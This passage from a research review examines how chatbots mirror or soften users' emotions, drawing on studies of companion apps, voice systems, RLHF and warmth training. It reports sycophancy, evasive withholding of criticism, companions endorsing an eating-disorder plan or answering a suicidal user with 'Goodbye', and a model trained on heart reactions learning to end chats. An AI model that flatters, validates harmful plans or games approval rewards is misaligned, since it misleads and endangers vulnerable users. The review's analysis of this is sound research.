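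Testing whether a model treats negative feelings differently requires comparing how far its tone falls when the user sounds unhappy with how far it rises when the user sounds happy. The invented valence scores below are for two models' replies to an unhappy, a neutral and a happy message.

| User | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both models sound much more positive than the unhappy user. But Model C's tone falls by 0.4 with the unhappy user and rises by 0.4 with a happy one, so it follows both moods equally. Model D's tone also rises by 0.4 but falls by only 0.1. A single regression line through Model D's replies has a slope of 0.31, which looks like ordinary, fairly weak mirroring and hides the difference between the rise and the fall. Most of the slopes reported for stories and supportive talk come from single lines like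 this.

### Companion chatbots after an emotional message

Chu and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They studied screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Users posted the screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and a vision model transcribed them. The researchers kept 17,822 of the 39,554 conversations, those in which a user's message scored above 0.5 for at least one emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversations are short, with about six messages counting both sides.

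The researchers tested the chatbots at three levels. They compared the user's and chatbot's average emotions over the whole conversation, paired each user message with its reply, and looked at the reply to the user's first emotional spike (a score above 0.5). The table gives the results of the first and last tests.

| Emotion | Chatbot's average minus user's | Chatbot's rise after the user's spike |
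|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| Love | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Sadness | −0.019 | 0.052 |
| Optimism | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Disgust | −0.064 | 0.037 |
| Surprise | −0.023 | 0.023 |
| Fear | −0.004 | 0.021 |
| Anger | −0.076 | 0.019 |

Over whole conversations, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than users and slightly more joy and optimism. By the study's own standard, only the differences for optimism and love are large enough to count as even small. For love, that classification depends on a rank-based measure, since the two averages are equal.

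The selection of conversations also affects this comparison, because every user had to have at least one emotional spike and the chatbots did not have to have any. In a conversation with three user messages, a single anger score of 0.6 adds 0.2 to the user's average. The chatbots could therefore seem to tone down anger only because the users were picked for strong feelings. The same selection should have made the chatbots look less joyful than users, so the finding that they showed slightly more joy and optimism is more convincing.

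In the paired messages, chatbots matched all eight emotions more often than chance. Negative messages also made positive emotions less likely in the reply. The link was modest, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and it rose to 0.23 after emotional spikes. Sad messages drew replies with more optimism and less joy, roughly the tone people use to console someone.

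The last column of the table is most relevant to the difference between Models C and D. It compares the chatbot's reply to a spike in an emotion with its own average for that emotion in the same conversation. The reply exceeds that average by a mean of 0.067 for the three positive emotions and 0.032 for anger, disgust, fear and sadness. The chatbots therefore responded about twice as strongly to positive feelings overall, although they followed sadness slightly more than optimism and followed anger least.

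Chu and colleagues describe these rises as amplifying the user's feeling, which is true only relative to the chatbot's usual level. The users' scores were above 0.5, and the chatbots' rose by less than 0.1. The real rises are probably somewhat larger than the table shows, because the chatbot's average seems to include the reply being tested. With three replies per conversation, a reply that scores 0.09 above the other two would appear to rise by only 0.06. This underestimate doesn't change the order of the emotions.

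### Hostility, self-harm and "emotional sycophancy"

An emotion score doesn't show whom the emotion is aimed at. In one of the published examples, a user swears at a chatbot, and its character screams in rage and asks what the user's problem is. In another, a user claims to have murdered the character's family, and the character calls the user a monster. Both replies sound angry at the user, but a friend who got angry on the user's behalf could get the same score.

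We therefore need to look at what chatbots write, as well as how it sounds, to learn whether they go along with users. An automated moderation tool flagged harmful content from users in about 27% of the conversations, mostly harassment, violence and sex. Chu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 sort the chatbots' replies. Chatbots played along or flirted in 60–70% of replies to sexual and violent messages and in 45% of replies to harassment. They refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. Polite refusals rose only to 12% when users wrote about harming themselves. One chatbot replied "Goodbye" to a user who wrote of planning to end their life that night.

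The November 2025 revision of the study calls this pattern emotional sycophancy. Sycophancy usually means that a model agrees with a user's opinions or flatters the user. Emotional sycophancy also includes mirroring the user's emotion, building on the scenario behind it, and validating the user's view of that scenario. The researchers worry that this could create an echo chamber that confirms people's distress or hostility.

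The concern is reasonable, but the study measured what chatbots wrote, not how it affected anyone. The most common theme was role-play, where playing along with violence may just mean writing the next part of a fight scene. GPT-4.1 also sorted the replies with only 61.3% accuracy when checked against human judgments. Self-harm content appeared in 0.75% of the conversations, or about 134, so the 12% is a rough figure. It is still alarming that so few replies to such messages were refusals, although a caring reply could also be safe, and could be better than a refusal.

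People usually post a screenshot because a conversation is funny, touching or shocking, so they have little reason to post one in which a chatbot answers an insult calmly. The collection therefore probably exaggerates how often chatbots respond angrily or play along. It also covers only models from 2022 and 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The study is good evidence that companion chatbots of that time could match almost any emotion a user expressed, but it can't show how often they did so in ordinary use.

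### A caring tone with harmful advice

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) avoided the problem with screenshots by generating their own conversations. A language model played nine at-risk users, including people with depression, an eating disorder or post-traumatic stress, and exchanged 1,674 pairs of messages with Replika.

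Replika's tone hardly changed. The most common emotion in its messages was curiosity (39.8%), followed by caring (20.7%), while anger, annoyance and disgust each made up less than 1%. Its tone did not match its users' anger, but GPT-5 classified 90.9% of its replies as supporting or mirroring what the user had written, and about 15% as harmful. When a simulated user with an eating disorder felt guilty about eating and planned to skip food for a day, Replika warmly promised to support the plan.

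How often Replika's replies were harmful depended heavily on the subject. More than half were harmful in a scenario about drinking or drugs and in three of the four scenarios about eating disorders, but none were in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. Replika may have had safeguards for suicide that did not cover less obvious dangers. The percentage for each scenario seems to rest on 32 replies or fewer. Juneja and Lomidze also designed the scenarios to be risky, so the results don't show how common harmful replies are in ordinary use. Character.AI did worse in the same scenarios. 35.7% of its replies were harmful, although its replies were mostly neutral or caring in tone.

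Emotional sycophancy therefore doesn't require matching the user's emotion. A gentle reply to a desperate message can endorse a bad plan and would still register as softening on a test of tone. The eight emotions Chu and colleagues analysed don't include curiosity or caring, so their tests would mostly have missed the tone Replika used here.

### Did GPT-4 "rebound" from negative questions?

The best-known claim that models resist negative feelings comes from *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't* (Bardol, 2025), a small experiment with GPT-4. Bardol wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions and asked the March 2025 model each version once. GPT-4 also rated its own answers as positive, neutral or negative.

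Bardol reports two patterns. The first is an "emotional rebound", in which GPT-4 answers negative wording in a neutral or positive way. The second is a "tone floor", a reluctance to answer neutral or positive wording negatively. Converted from percentages to numbers of answers, the main results are:

| Wording of the question | Negative answers | Neutral answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
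| Negative | 6 | 28 | 18 |
| Neutral | 6 | 38 | 8 |
| Positive | 1 | 25 | 26 |

By this count, negatively worded prompts got negative answers in 11.5% of cases, no more often than neutrally worded ones did. The abstract gives about 14%, but that seems to be the share of negative answers to all 156 prompts, whatever their wording. The text gives a third figure, 27% (14 of 52).

The third figure fits the rest of the paper best. Bardol gives totals of 21 negative and 44 positive answers, but the table adds up to 13 and 52. The totals would match if eight of the answers to negative wording that the table counts as positive were negative. Negative wording would then have drawn 14 negative answers and 10 positive ones, leaving hardly any rebound.

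Even with reliable counts, the experiment would not measure emotional tone. The positive version of one question is "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration, isn't it?" and the negative version is "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" The negative version takes the opposite side but is no sadder or angrier. Under the self-rating instructions, the model also judges whether its answer takes an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. If GPT-4 replies to the doubtful version that coffee does help, this counts as a positive answer to a negative prompt, which could be mistaken for cheering someone up when GPT-4 has only disagreed about coffee.

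The tone floor has the same explanation. GPT-4 rarely answered "no" to a claim that the user had called obvious, perhaps because it tends to agree with users or because many of the claims were true. On sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, Bardol reports negative answers to 67% of the negative wordings and none of the positive ones. That is a large difference, although Bardol concludes that the wording stopped mattering on these topics.

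GPT-4 may well soften unhappy messages, since it usually sounded more positive than its users in the supportive conversations discussed earlier. But this experiment adds very little evidence that it does.

The GPT-4 result also doesn't contradict the results for companion chatbots, because the two studies differed in setting, prompts and measurement. The companions played characters, often in romantic or violent stories, while GPT-4 had no character and was told to answer clearly and informatively in at most four sentences. The users in the screenshots expressed anger, sadness and love, while the negative prompts to GPT-4 mostly expressed doubt. The companion study measured how far a chatbot's emotion rose above its usual level, and the GPT-4 study measured whether an answer was positive or negative. A model could both follow a user's sadness and soften it, for example by raising its own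 sadness score from 0.05 to 0.10 when the user's reaches 0.70, while telling the user that things will probably improve.

### Anger, sadness and joy in newer assistants

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* that a reply's tone can be separated from its position. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, posts in which people described a conflict and their own part in it. Each model first judged the post as a stranger's story and then replied to it as a message from the user. When replying to the user, the models dropped between 28% and 46% of their critical judgments. Some of this may be because the second version did not include a request for an evaluation.

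The researchers then repeated the second step, but told the model that the user had been feeling angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. The post stayed the same, so any change had to come from the user's supposed mood. All seven moods made the models less critical on average. The share of dropped criticisms rose by 12.9 percentage points for lonely users, 10.3 for distressed users and 7.8 for joyful ones. Negative moods had a somewhat larger effect, but most of the effect seems to come from mentioning any feeling, good or bad.

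The difference was clearer for posts that expressed an unpopular opinion. If a model had partly agreed with an opinion when judging it independently, it became more likely to agree fully when the user was happy and to take no position when the user was unhappy. When GPT-4o had disagreed outright, telling it that the user was angry raised the share of replies that avoided the question by 63 percentage points. That figure comes from only about 38 posts, but GPT-5 and Gemini showed a similar shift.

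Models also differed in which cues affected them. Claude's responses changed little when a background instruction described the user's mood, but changed more when users described it themselves. When users said they were distressed, Claude's share of dropped criticisms rose by 16 percentage points.

Li and colleagues call this avoidance evasive sycophancy. It is another reason not to assume that a soft reply is good or bad support. A lonely user who gets a kind message with no opinion may feel understood, but may never learn of the model's negative assessment of their behavior.

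This experiment doesn't show whether the models' own tone fell with sadness or rose with joy. No one seems to have published a test of this for the text assistants of 2026. The simple experiment suggested earlier, with one request written in several moods, would test it, as long as the task and any claims in the request stay the same.

### Voice systems

Voice models receive a user's tone as well as their words, so they could in principle follow emotions that the words don't express. *SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,419 excerpts from recorded conversations between people. Each excerpt ended with a question, which seven models answered aloud in place of the original speaker. An automatic emotion recogniser then rated valence and arousal (how energetic or agitated a voice sounds). The table gives the correlation between the question and the answer on each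 measure.

| Who answered | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT-audio-1.5 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (native audio) | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-realtime-2 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Mini-Omni | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Most models followed the valence of the question almost as closely as people did, but barely followed its arousal. Arousal is the main difference between excitement and contentment, which are both positive, and between anger and sadness, which are both negative. A system that follows only valence will therefore tend to answer an excited user as if they were merely pleased, and a furious one as if they were a little down. The results don't separate positive from negative questions, so we can't tell from them whether these systems behave more like Model C or Model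 D.

Models may respond flatly partly because they miss milder feelings in the voice. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) had synthetic voices read out 353 tasks, such as maths and science questions. Some versions had frustrated wording, some a frustrated voice, and some both. When only the voice was frustrated, none of the eight models tested, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, detected it in more than 3.1% of recordings. Human listeners who had to label short excerpts "neutral" or "frustrated" were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But seven of the models recognised strong acted anger in 73–100% of recordings.

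The models detected frustrated wording much more often, in 40–75% of cases, but their answers kept the same style, neither matching the frustration nor soothing it. That may be sensible when the user wants the answer to a maths problem, and the result may not hold in a conversation about the user's day.

Even strong emotion in the voice may have little effect if the words are calm. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems act as emergency dispatchers calling back after a dropped call. The caller was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five attempts, as they did with a calm caller. Yet three of the four reliably recognised the distress when asked about it directly. When instructed to pay attention to the caller's voice, the systems mentioned the distress more often but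 still ended the call. The test concerns what the systems do, not how they sound, but it also suggests that they respond mainly to words.

A speaker's tone of voice can still affect how well a model stays in character. In *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of spoken role-play, the score for staying in character varied by up to 5.6 points depending on whether the same lines were spoken in a happy, angry, sad or neutral voice. The score for emotion in the model's own speech varied by only 0.5 points.

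Research on excitement is especially thin, but *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, does score how models respond to it. It gives top marks to replies that match a happy user's energy and build on their good news, and the lowest mark to replies that dampen it, for example by telling the user not to get too excited. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the voice company Hume AI, applies the opposite standard to anger. People rate whether a voice agent stays composed with a hostile user and steers the conversation back to the problem. A model that did well on both tests would match users' excitement but not their anger, much like Model D.

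## Why do models follow the user's tone?

Chatbots usually follow the user's tone to some extent and sound more positive than the user. These two patterns can have different causes, because a change in training can make a model more positive on average without affecting how closely it follows the user's tone. The main candidate causes are the human text that models learn from, post-training, and the instructions that developers add.

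### Predicting human replies

In human conversations, the mood of one message helps predict the words of the next. People answer news of a death with condolences and news of a wedding with congratulations. A model that ignored the mood would predict those words less accurately, so training pushes it to take mood into account, even if nobody intends to teach it to mirror the user's tone.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 two prompts that differ in a single word. In both, a user who has been married for ten years is planning a big anniversary party and asks what to do. The user says things have been really "good" lately in one prompt and really "hard" in the other. For simplicity, suppose a model can begin its reply in only three ways, with these invented valence scores and probabilities.

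| Opening | Valence | Probability after "good" | Probability after "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulations! | 0.8 | 50% | 10% |
| Here are some ideas. | 0.0 | 45% | 50% |
| I'm sorry to hear that. | −0.4 | 5% | 40% |

The expected valence after "good" is 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × (−0.4) = 0.38. After "hard", the same calculation gives −0.08. Changing one word of the user's message from "good" to "hard" therefore lowers the expected valence of the reply's opening by 0.46. The difference tends to carry over into the rest of the reply, because the model predicts each further word from both the user's message and what it has already written.

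Text prediction may also account for part of the positivity bias. People often answer sadness with comfort, as the Crisis Text Line volunteers did, and comfort sounds more positive than sadness. Even without post-training, a model that predicted such replies perfectly would sound more positive than the unhappy users it was answering.

### Models before and after post-training

If mirroring comes from text prediction, models should show it before post-training. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Susanne Schmalwieser and Benjamin Roth, August 2025) tested this for writing style. The researchers had models take over one speaker, from the sixth message on, in English conversations from three collections (everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews). They used eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, each in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned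 version, which had also gone through post-training.

This gave 48 combinations of model and collection. The table shows the share in which the model's replies were significantly closer to the preceding message than a random message was, and the share in which they were significantly closer than the person's actual reply.

| Feature | Closer than a random message | Closer than the person's reply |
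|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
| Shared vocabulary | 85% | 79% |
| Names | 100% | 35% |
| Function words | 92% | 10–56%, depending on the type |

Models often adapted their length and vocabulary more than people did. Pretrained models generally adapted more than instruction-tuned ones, which adapted significantly less than people in 16 comparisons, each of a single type of function word. Names were an exception, as instruction-tuned models repeated them more than people did, while pretrained models were closer to the human level.

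Some of the extra adaptation is an artefact of how matches are counted. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer words like "some" than people did, whatever the preceding message contained. Most messages in these dialogues contain no such word, so a reply without one usually counts as a match.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth doubt that models adapt for the same reasons as people, because in their view models have no social goals, such as gaining approval. Models and people also differed in which types of words they adapted. The researchers suggest that models adapt because they are pretrained on complete documents, often by a single author, in which later sentences tend to match the style of earlier ones.

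That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also distinguished between the two speakers. On most measures, a model's first reply was more like the earlier messages of the person it replaced than like those of the other speaker. The same was true of people's own replies. The models must also have learned from dialogue that each speaker has their own manner.

The study measured style and capped replies at 40 tokens. It is good evidence that models match many features of a message without post-training, but valence still needs the same comparison.

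Agreement with the user seems to have a different origin. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares how often models change their answers in response to cues such as the user's opinion. In four of five cases, the pretrained version changed its answers only about 0.2–4% as often as the post-trained one. A pretrained model can therefore match the style of a message while almost never changing its answer to fit the opinion in it. Emotional sycophancy involves both style matching and agreement, which may come from different stages of training.

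### How rewards change the tone

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns from their choices to give each reply a reward, a score for how much people would like it. Training then makes replies with high rewards more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process, in which

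new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the reply's reward, β is the strength of the training, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose raters like cheerful openings whatever the user's news, so that e^(βr) is 3 for "Congratulations!" and 1 for the other two openings. After "hard", multiplying each opening's probability by its factor gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, which add up to 1.20. The probability of "Congratulations!" therefore rises from 10% to 0.30 / 1.20 = 25%. If raters instead like openings that suit the news, the factor of 3 goes to "Congratulations!" after "good" and to "I'm sorry to hear that" after "hard". The table gives the expected valence for both kinds of reward, and for a stronger preference for cheerfulness, with a factor of 20.

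| Training | After "good" | After "hard" | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Reward for cheerful openings | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Reward for suitable openings | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Strong reward for cheerful openings | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

A moderate preference for cheerfulness makes the model more positive on average but hardly changes mirroring, which is how much its tone depends on the user's news. A preference for suitable replies makes mirroring much stronger and leaves the average tone almost the same. If the preference for cheerfulness is very strong, mirroring weakens because the model congratulates most people even when things have been hard.

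Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a feature of replies more common if, among the replies the model would have given without that training, those with the feature tend to have higher values of e^(βr). They apply this result to agreement with false beliefs, but the proof also covers valence. In their account, training amplifies a preference already in the reward, so its effect depends largely on which replies people like.

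Meta has some evidence from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would get a heart emoji, and used its predictions as part of the reward for a version of Llama 3. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the predictions a small weight in the reward raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

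The replies became more cheerful, according to both a sentiment classifier and the researchers' own reading. Their length changed by no more than 2%, so longer messages can't explain the higher scores. In one example, the reply to an unhappy user added that "tough times are temporary" and that things can improve. Training on hearts therefore seems to have made replies to both good and bad news more cheerful.

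The version with the larger weight also scored 16% lower on helpfulness and used "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model had learned to end chats. Han and colleagues did not measure how closely replies followed users' moods, so this is direct evidence for a cause of positivity bias but not of mirroring.

### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

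Training a model to sound warmer can also change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

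The warmer models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations, which match the first two causes of tone. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on their conversations may learn to associate warmth with reluctance to contradict. Raters may also prefer a warm reply to a correct one. The first explanation would fit the result for sadness particularly well, since people are probably most reluctant to correct someone who is upset.

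To check whether the extra training itself had caused the errors, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the original models, and sometimes better.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that the comparison also needs replies with their original tone. They trained three small models on chatbot conversations with either the original replies or warm ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's score.

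| Model | Replies used in training | Maths | Common misconceptions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | −14 | −9 | −2 |
| Llama | Warm | +2 | −9 | −6 |
| Qwen | Original | +1 | −9 | −5 |
| Qwen | Warm | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| DeepSeek | Original | −27 | −3 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | Warm | −23 | −2 | −5 |

Training on the original replies did as much damage overall as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to training on conversations that differ from the test questions.

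Both studies may be right about their own models. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations as the earlier study. In that earlier study, only the smallest model's general knowledge declined. General damage from the extra training could therefore have hidden a smaller effect of warmth. In one respect, the cold replies are also a better comparison for the warm replies than the originals are, because GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold ones, while original and rewritten replies may differ in more than tone.

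The later study was also unlikely to detect a rise in sycophancy, because its Llama model resisted the user's view in only 3.7% of cases even before any extra training. When the researchers instead trained it on a mixture of tones, with firm replies to mistaken users and warm ones to distressed users, it resisted in 9.6% of cases. This is still very low, but it suggests that a model can learn to be warm in some situations without becoming more agreeable in others.

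### Instructions and personas

Developers can also set a chatbot's tone with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into system prompts, they found similar but smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy.

Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama. Prompts that asked for warmth reliably raised both models' empathy ratings. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's maths score fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. Even with the best prompt for resisting the user's view, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the user in 89% of cases and Llama in 77%. Instructions about tone therefore have a limited effect on agreement.

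An instruction's wording should determine whether it changes a model's average tone or how much the model mirrors the user's tone. An instruction to "be warm" should brighten every reply. One of the eight prompts included an instruction similar to "be warm when the user is upset and direct otherwise", which makes the tone depend on the user's mood.

But models adapt to users even without such instructions. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth only told their models to continue the conversation. In Fundal and Bizzoni's study, the models got the same instructions as the human writers but followed the other participant's tone more closely than the humans did.

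### Emotion concepts inside a model

As a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gives an arrow for each emotion, much like the one that projection uses to score valence.

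These arrows are closely tied to text prediction. The "sad" arrow makes words such as "grief" and "lonely" more likely and makes "excited" and exclamation marks less likely. In the anniversary example, the user described the party in the same words both times, but the "happy" arrow was much more active just before the reply when things had been good than when they had been hard.

Claude does not simply copy the user's emotion into its reply. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which a suitable reply would differ in tone from the message, such as a complaint about a useless answer. The emotions active at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those active just before the reply (r = 0.11), and "loving" became more active between these two points in all eight cases. The emotions active just before the reply predicted those in the reply itself well (r = 0.87).

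The 0.11 shows that Claude can represent a user's anger and still prepare a kind answer. It doesn't show how closely Claude usually follows its users' tone, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts with this mismatch.

Claude also represents the two speakers' emotions separately. In dialogues where these emotions varied independently, the researchers found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. Both sets worked the same way whether the speakers were a user and a chatbot or characters called Person 1 and Person 2. This supports the pretraining explanation, because a model needs to track who feels what to predict the dialogue in a novel, and that task isn't specific to chatbots.

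The researchers tested whether the arrows affect replies by adding them to the model's activations, a method called steering. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally explained this politely as coincidence and selective memory. With the "loving" arrow added, it called the paintings "a profound gift". Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic in general, and subtracting them made it harsher. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also reports that steering can shift the emotional tone of text in several models and languages.

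These experiments change the emotion the model is about to express, so they test only the last step between the user's mood and the reply. To test the whole path, an experiment would have to change the model's representation of the user's emotion while keeping the user's words the same, then measure the valence of the reply.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cautions that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user or a fictional character, and that steering may work just because models use emotion concepts to predict text. This is a good reason not to infer that Claude feels anything, but emotion vectors could still explain why models mirror a user's tone, since that explanation requires only that emotion concepts affect the prediction.

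The same method shows that post-training doesn't always make a model more cheerful. Post-training made concepts such as "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before Claude's replies, and made "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. When a user called the model basically perfect, the pretrained version wrote that it was "flattered", while the final version wrote that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

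The shift was very similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (r = 0.90), as we would expect if post-training mostly changed Claude's general tone and not its response to particular moods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the darkest passages in Fundal and Bizzoni's stories, though that may be unrelated to the change in its general tone.

### Separating the causes

Text prediction best explains why models mirror a user's tone at all, since models match the style of a message before post-training and represent emotions in much the same way whoever is speaking. Post-training and instructions better explain how positive a model sounds on average. Training on heart reactions made Meta's model sound more positive, while Anthropic's training seems to have made Claude more subdued. Post-training and instructions can also change how a model mirrors, if raters or developers want its tone to depend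 on the user's mood.

A first test would run the experiment suggested earlier, with the same requests written in several moods, on open models available both with and without post-training. Each model version would get a plain instruction and a warm one. If text prediction causes mirroring, the pretrained models' replies should already be more negative for sad requests and more positive for happy ones. If post-training causes the positivity bias, replies should be more positive on average after post-training.

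This would not settle whether mirroring comes from human conversation, because pretrained models may also have learned it from chatbots. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the pretrained version of Claude about being shut down, it already described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic.

A stricter test would train two small models from scratch on the same human conversations, one with the original replies and the other with replies rewritten so that their tone is unrelated to the preceding message. If both models followed the user's tone equally well, the explanation that models learn to do this from human dialogue would be wrong. If only the first did, researchers could reward some copies of the second for cheerful replies and others for suitable ones, to see whether either reward alone is enough to produce mirroring.

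## Why might people follow a model's tone less?

In the Danish story experiments, models followed people's tone more closely than people followed the models' tone. People may follow a model's tone less closely than they would another person's, or they may treat a model like any other partner while the model follows unusually closely. Both explanations fit the results, so to decide between them we need to know how closely people follow each other's tone.

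### People take up little from any partner

Fundal and colleagues made that comparison for the content of the stories. They had a separate language model predict each passage, first from the earlier story alone and then with the partner's latest passage added. Surprisal measures how unexpected the text was. A word the model gives a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits. If adding the partner's latest passage lowers the average surprisal of the next passage from 3 bits to 2, the uptake is (3 − 2) / 3 = 33%.

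| Who wrote the passage | Uptake when a person writes next | Uptake when a model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Model | 12.0% | 38.4% |

Uptake of emotional tone depended mainly on who was replying, averaging 14.6% for people and 34.2% for models. People took up little even from each other, so the unusual result is the models' high uptake.

The percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat. People's passages are harder to predict to begin with (about 4.7 bits per token, against 3.4 for models), so the same improvement is a smaller share of the total. The partner's passage made people's passages easier to predict by about 0.6 to 0.8 bits, and models' passages by about 1.0 to 1.3 bits. The measure also gives higher scores to obvious continuations. If one writer puts a locked door in the story, a model might have the heroine look for the key, while a person might have her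 burn the house down. Both continuations respond to the door, but the search for the key is easier for a language model to predict.

People took up less from models than from other people, which may have been partly because they were reluctant to follow a model. But the models' passages also contained less new information. The story so far accounted for 52.8% of the information in a model's passage, compared with 30.2% in a person's. This can't be the whole explanation, since models took up a lot from copies of themselves, whose passages were about as predictable. People also knew when their partner was a model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of the text.

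Models sometimes follow their partners less closely than people do. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing ambiguous figures made of simple shapes, so that the other could pick the right one from a grid. Two people soon settle on a short name, such as "the ice skater". People playing with GPT-5 often proposed names like this, but GPT-5 did not adopt them. By the last of five blocks, pairs of people found the right figure 93% of the time, compared with about 70% for pairs made up of a person and GPT-5.

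When two people played together, the overlap in wording between successive descriptions of a figure rose from about 0.23 to 0.43. When a person played with GPT-5, it started at about the same level but rose only to 0.30. People stayed closer to the previous description if it had worked, whichever partner they had. GPT-5 did this when it played with a copy of itself, but not reliably when it played with a person. The model seems to have been the less adaptive partner in this game, so the result from the stories may depend on the task.

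### Plans and tasks

People may follow a model's tone less because they have their own plans for the text. A writer who wants a tragedy will return to a tragic tone after a cheerful passage from the model. In Fundal and Bizzoni's stories, people's passages resembled their own previous passage slightly more than they resembled the model's passage in between (p = .005). Models showed no reliable difference. The result for people is a little surprising, because the model's passage was more recent and the writer was supposed to continue from it.

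But the difference was only 0.012 on a scale where identical passages score 1. It is also a difference in content, not tone, and a writer's favourite words could explain it as easily as a plan could. Still, a plan would also explain why people take up little from each other. Researchers could test the idea on models by giving one of two copies a secret outline with a sad ending and checking whether that copy follows its partner's tone less.

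In everyday use, the user's task may have a similar effect. Mitiaeva and Xiao note that ChatGPT's users initiate and the assistant responds, while the people in their comparison talk as equals. An assistant has to attend to the user's needs to do its job, but someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed has no reason to attend to the assistant's tone. The relationship between customers and shop staff may be just as uneven. The story experiments gave people and models the same instructions, so the instructions didn't create these roles, but post-training may have made the models behave like assistants anyway.

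People may follow a machine more than a person when doing so serves their own purpose. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) studied second-language learners who practised speaking with an AI and with people. The conversations with the AI had only a third as many turns, but the paper links the AI's speech to greater short-term uptake and stronger imitation of sentence structure, after adjusting for how much language the learners heard. Learners want to pick up good phrasing, which the AI's regular sentences supply, but they have no such reason to pick up its cheerfulness.

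### A tone that barely varies

Nobody can follow changes in a tone that never changes. If a chatbot sounds mildly cheerful in every message, its tone can't predict the ups and downs in the user's. For example, suppose that a one-point rise in the model's valence raises the valence of the user's next message by 0.3, and that everything else affecting the user's tone has a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected correlation is

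r = 0.3s / √((0.3s)² + 0.4²)

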